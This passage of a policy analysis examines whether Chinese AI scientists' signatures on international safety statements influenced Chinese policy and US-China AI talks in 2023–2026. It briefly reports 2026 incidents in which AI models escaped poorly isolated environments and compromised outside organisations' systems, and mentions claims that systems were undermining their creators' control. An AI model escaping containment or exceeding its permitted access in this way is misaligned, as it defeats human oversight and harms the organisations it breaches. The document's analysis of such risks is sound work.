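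They considered cyberattacks the most urgent threat. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and could finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. They forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". Biological misuse was following more slowly, although in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

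To deal with cyberattacks, the signatories asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds. A model that reached one would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. Trusted defenders would get early access to the model so that they could fix the weaknesses it found. The signatories wanted to write these rules into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not define a legal compact. It could be a treaty between states or, since they named governments and developers as the parties, a contract between a country and its own AI companies.

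Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The scientists now described releasing such a model as irreversible. At Ditchley they had wanted to shut down every copy of a dangerous system, including open-source ones. In London they accepted that this would be too late and wanted controls applied before release instead.

The signatories were less careful about the size of the danger. In the English text, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but in the official Chinese translation it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The signatories gave no calculation for either pair of figures, so both are best read as rhetoric.

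### Has the London forecast come true?

The forecast runs until April 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. It will be hard to prove wrong later, because the signatories did not list the capabilities they meant, and an attacker can "gain access" to a capability without using it. They had written that some frontier systems could already carry out operations that once took specialists weeks, and that anyone with access to those systems could do the same. If so, the forecast would come true as soon as such models became widely available with safeguards that an unskilled attacker could get around. In June 2026 only a select few had access to the most powerful models, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

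Government agencies expected much the same as the scientists. Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* reports that on 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could reshape cyber capabilities "within months rather than years" and that AI was lowering barriers for malicious actors. In a July white paper, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) wrote that criminals and state-linked groups were attempting to use AI models to carry out attacks from beginning to end. The white paper is better evidence than the agencies' warning, which was another forecast, but it reports attempts rather than successful attacks.

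The scientists also predicted that AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably cause "significant damage" in the coming year. This is easier to test, and so far no publicly known case clearly fits. Such a case would involve a small group with little skill using AI to shut down a hospital, a power grid or something similar. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, according to the security company IOActive (2026). It believed that about 75 percent were linked to hostile states, which leaves about 50 with no suspected link. The figures do not show how many of these involved AI, and nearly all of the period came before the London meeting, so they are useful mainly as a baseline for the following year.

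In the most striking incidents of 2026, AI models got out of poorly isolated environments and compromised the systems of outside organisations. After several organisations disclosed that their own models had done this, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) in October. The signatories blamed weak containment and also called for better alignment, meaning more reliable control over what a model tries to do.

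These incidents support half of the London forecast, because a model that can break into an outside organisation by accident could presumably do so for a criminal who got past its safeguards. But no criminal was involved, so the incidents are closer to the loss of control that the scientists had discussed in Shanghai. By December 2026 the scientists appear to have been right about how capable the models would become, but the damage they expected from non-state attackers had not clearly occurred.

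### More specific demands and a turn towards misuse

The demands became easier to check between 2023 and 2026, though not in every way. At Ditchley the scientists wanted advanced systems to be "demonstrably aligned" with their designers' intent, but nobody knew how to demonstrate that. In London they asked for two measures that an inspector could check. Companies that make custom DNA would screen every order for dangerous sequences, and developers would verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous models.

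The statements became less specific about numbers. The spending target was "one third" in the Ditchley statement and "a significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending in the Venice statement, and the London statement has none. The London signatories specified the kind of measure they wanted, but left governments and developers to decide how capable a model must be before a delay applies.

The Beijing list may help to explain why the scientists moved towards practical defences. They said in Shanghai that some systems were already undermining their creators' control, and in London that some could carry out serious cyberattacks. Within about two years, then, systems had come close to, and arguably crossed, at least two of the Beijing red lines, while developers carried on. Once such systems existed, a ban on building them was no longer enough.

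The focus turned suddenly towards misuse between the Shanghai and London meetings, which were only nine months apart. Misuse had been part of the statements since Ditchley, but the Shanghai meeting was mainly about deception and loss of control. In London, the scientists mentioned loss of control near the end of their statement, as one of the broader risks ahead.

Zhang had discussed both dangers before London. In a December 2025 lecture, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he said that the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from "low" to "medium", and that deception by AI models was becoming more prominent. He expected truly autonomous artificial general intelligence to take another 15 to 20 years, which would give him good reason to deal with misuse first.

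Politics may also be part of the reason the statement leaves out states. Terrorists and criminals threaten both China and the West, so scientists from both sides can condemn them without accusing anyone's government. Reuters' *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says* (2026) reports that three days after the London meeting, the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency told the country to brace for more attacks linked to hostile states. His agency counts China among those states. A joint statement about state hackers would have been much harder for Yao and Zhang to sign, but leaving states out meant omitting the attackers Britain blames for most of the serious incidents on its infrastructure.

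## Whether the signatures affected Chinese policy and talks with the West

There is good evidence that the three professors' signatures showed Western readers that influential people in China worried about advanced AI. The evidence that the signatures helped to build institutions is mixed, and the evidence that they influenced governments is thin.

### What Western readers took from the signatures

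Western writers on AI policy use the signatures as evidence. In a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues cite Yao's and Xue's authorship of the *Science* version as an example of how outspoken Xue has been abroad. They conclude that the experts around the two men "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks.

MIRI's July 2026 memo collects Chinese statements as signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has to answer the objection that China would never join one. Seven of the memo's twelve entries are official statements or agreements, and the other five concern CnAISDA and individual experts. MIRI counts Zeng Yi's signatures on the extinction sentence and on an earlier call to pause giant AI experiments. It includes Yao and Xue for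 their public remarks and their positions at CnAISDA, but it leaves out Zhang and the October 2023 paper.

So a group looking for signs of Chinese concern could make its case without the paper. The memo also infers what the Chinese government would agree to from what some professors believe, which the signatures alone cannot support. Singer and colleagues, who know the same people better, say the safety group holds a minority position in policy circles that care mostly about development and competitiveness.

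The signatures seem to have drawn more notice from think tanks and safety campaigners than from governments. In their reported remarks on the 2026 talks with China, neither President Trump nor his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, cited Chinese scientists' worries as a reason to negotiate.

### CnAISDA and the international reports

Yao and Xue have a much more visible connection to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. (MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, when the Carnegie study came out.) Xue's Institute for AI International Governance hosted the Paris event with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced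 at Bletchley.

In Singer and colleagues' account, those two institutes gave China's safety experts the idea of a Chinese counterpart. When the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. Rival candidates then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some claimed on their websites to represent the Chinese institute. The eventual solution was a network of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose between them. With that much competition, China would probably have ended up with some counterpart even without Yao and Xue. They and their colleagues probably had more effect on who would lead it. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

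A document from CnAISDA's launch event is the best evidence that the new body took up ideas from the scientists' statements. In the English version, CnAISDA called for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yao and Xue had signed a plan built around such thresholds in Venice five months earlier. In the Chinese version, CnAISDA called for early warnings about such systems but did not mention thresholds. Both versions encourage countries to invest more in safety research, but neither repeats the demand for a third of R&D budgets.

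CnAISDA had few resources of its own at launch. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain had founded its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. The website was only in English. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but it was unclear which ministry had given it. The name also varied with the audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

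CnAISDA also had no role in testing models, which is a central task of the British and American institutes. Several of its members already ran tests, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of these tests were for output that might damage China's image, and others were for advice on making dangerous chemicals. But CnAISDA had no power to make a Chinese company submit a model to anyone.

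Singer and colleagues suggested that an early test of its influence in China would be how seriously the country's leaders treated frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments followed. MIRI records that Premier Li Qiang spoke there and called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". This diplomatic proposal did not oblige Chinese developers to do anything.

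A year later MIRI still described CnAISDA as China's AI safety institute, with Yao, Xue and Zeng among its leaders. It is unclear whether CnAISDA has gained staff, money or a testing role since its launch. China has since established another international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, five specialists commented on the July 2026 conference. Two discussed China's bid for influence over global AI governance at length, but none mentioned CnAISDA.

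The three men also worked on international scientific reports. Singer and colleagues write that three leading Chinese scientists helped to oversee Bengio's International AI Safety Report, but name only Zhang, a senior adviser, and Zeng. The third was probably Yao. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, was on the report's writing team. Xue and Zhang then helped Bengio, Russell and others plan the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities for AI safety. These projects kept several of the October 2023 paper's co-authors working together after relations between their governments had cooled. Neither project commits any government to act on its findings.

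### The official record in China

Chinese leaders have spoken about AI risk more often and more specifically since 2023. Most of what they did came after the signatures but has no known connection to them.

| Date | Official step | Known link to the three men |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Communist Party decision to set up an AI safety supervision system | None, though the Beijing dialogue had presented its red lines to senior officials four months earlier |
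| April 2025 | Study session on AI by the Politburo, the Party's top leadership | Possible influence from the group around CnAISDA, according to Singer and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech on loss of control at the World AI Conference | None |
| September 2026 | Agreement with the United States on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | None |

The 2024 decision came from the Third Plenum, a meeting where the Party's leaders set out their economic and social plans for the next five years. They listed AI supervision alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks they meant. The official explanation covered jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which differ considerably from Yao and Bengio's concerns. A senior official in Jiangsu province came closer to those concerns in a *People's Daily* article about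 the decision, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

At its April 2025 session, only the second it had devoted to AI, the Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and wanted systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think a recent speech by Xi, apparently the one he gave there, suggests that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking. This is their most direct claim of influence, and it seems to rest on how closely the leaders' language had come to resemble the scientists'.

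But Chinese officials used similar language before any of the three men had signed the October 2023 paper. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and for people to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI quotes the speech but does not remark that it came three months before the paper and the Ditchley meeting. Xue might still have influenced this language, because he chaired the committee whose 2021 norms required human control. If so, he did it by advising the government rather than by signing a Western paper.

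Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 comes closest to the main concern in the October 2023 paper. He said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised loss of control in relation to future technologies in general.

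Arcesati is careful about what Xi meant by "control". In Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to favour a broad definition, in which people keep their judgment and power in an age of AI. Someone could share that aim without worrying that a model might escape. But Xi also distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which might mean that he is worried about flaws in the models themselves.

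Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, offers an explanation in the same forum that does not depend on advice from Tsinghua. While Chinese models lagged, leaders could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now those models are close to the frontier, and China wants foreign customers and a leading role in global governance. It therefore has to show that it understands the fears of foreign audiences, including the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who called for red lines in 2025. On this view, scientists' statements affect Beijing mainly as a sign of opinion abroad.

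### The talks with the United States

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first exchange took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). CnAISDA, which Yao and Xue helped create for talks with foreign institutes, had no visible part in the exchange.

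During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council expected it "in" November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

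The agreement resembles some of the scientists' demands, such as incident reporting and cooperation between national authorities. But the two rivals already had a history of nuclear hotlines, so they had little need for scientists to suggest one for AI. Prominent people in technology and politics had also been demanding stricter regulation for weeks before the summit, which gave both leaders a more immediate reason to announce something.

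There is one slight sign of unofficial dialogue around the official talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed people involved in China–US relations on AI for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, including an unnamed core participant in Track II talks. A source close to the Chinese negotiators said the two sides had left specific problems for November because time was very short in September. The commentator thought they should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report and how quickly. IDAIS scientists have worked on these questions for years. But the Track II participant may have had no connection with IDAIS, and the interview doesn't show that the participant advised the negotiators.

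Bessent also expected that in November the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

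Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result was Bessent's statement afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. This extended the position Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024, that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

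It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would itself advance the dialogue, but Xinhua reported no special session on AI there. On 24 November Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still described the next round as set for that month. Abiri thought that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what in 2023 Yao, Xue and Zhang had wanted regulators to settle.

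### How much influence do the scientists have?

Competition explains much of what the two governments have done since. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Bessent then argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Talks can also serve competition. Former American officials told Chow that a safety dialogue would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Each side could therefore want the dialogue without accepting the scientists' view of the danger.

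The rivalry also makes direct contact between institutes difficult. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's members, on a trade blacklist. Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that this could hinder American dealings with the network. They expected the network to find partners more easily elsewhere. Singapore, for example, had already worked with the Beijing academy on red-teaming.

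Singer and colleagues are also sceptical about Beijing's motives. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home was economic growth. A network with no budget and no testing role fits that explanation well, because it can represent China abroad without slowing any Chinese company.

Yet the same study contains the best evidence that the scientists' ideas can spread inside China. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries made if-then commitments like those proposed in the October 2023 paper. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed in Paris. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry then wrote a domestic version, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Many more Chinese companies were evidently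 willing to make such promises to a Chinese body than at a foreign summit.

Two of the first three companies had contact with the dialogues two months before Seoul, when Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement and 01.AI's chief executive heard the scientists present their red lines. The meeting may have persuaded them, but it is just as possible that it attracted companies already seeking international respectability. Singer and colleagues credit groups within CnAISDA, but not the three men personally, with bringing the international discussion into China. The commitments are also voluntary.

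Open-source AI is a harder test of the scientists' influence because their advice on it conflicts with China's commercial interests. Chinese companies are among the world's leading developers of models that anyone can download. When Fu introduced CnAISDA in 2025, she publicly disagreed with Bengio about such models, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find. Yao and Zhang took the more cautious side in April 2026, when they signed the London statement, which called for controls before release.

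Three months later Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina that cheap, popular models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Still, she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to its open models, but she cannot tell whether officials fear unsafe AI or the loss of Chinese know-how. Either fear could lead to similar restrictions, so a policy that matched the London statement would not show that Yao and Zhang had persuaded anyone.
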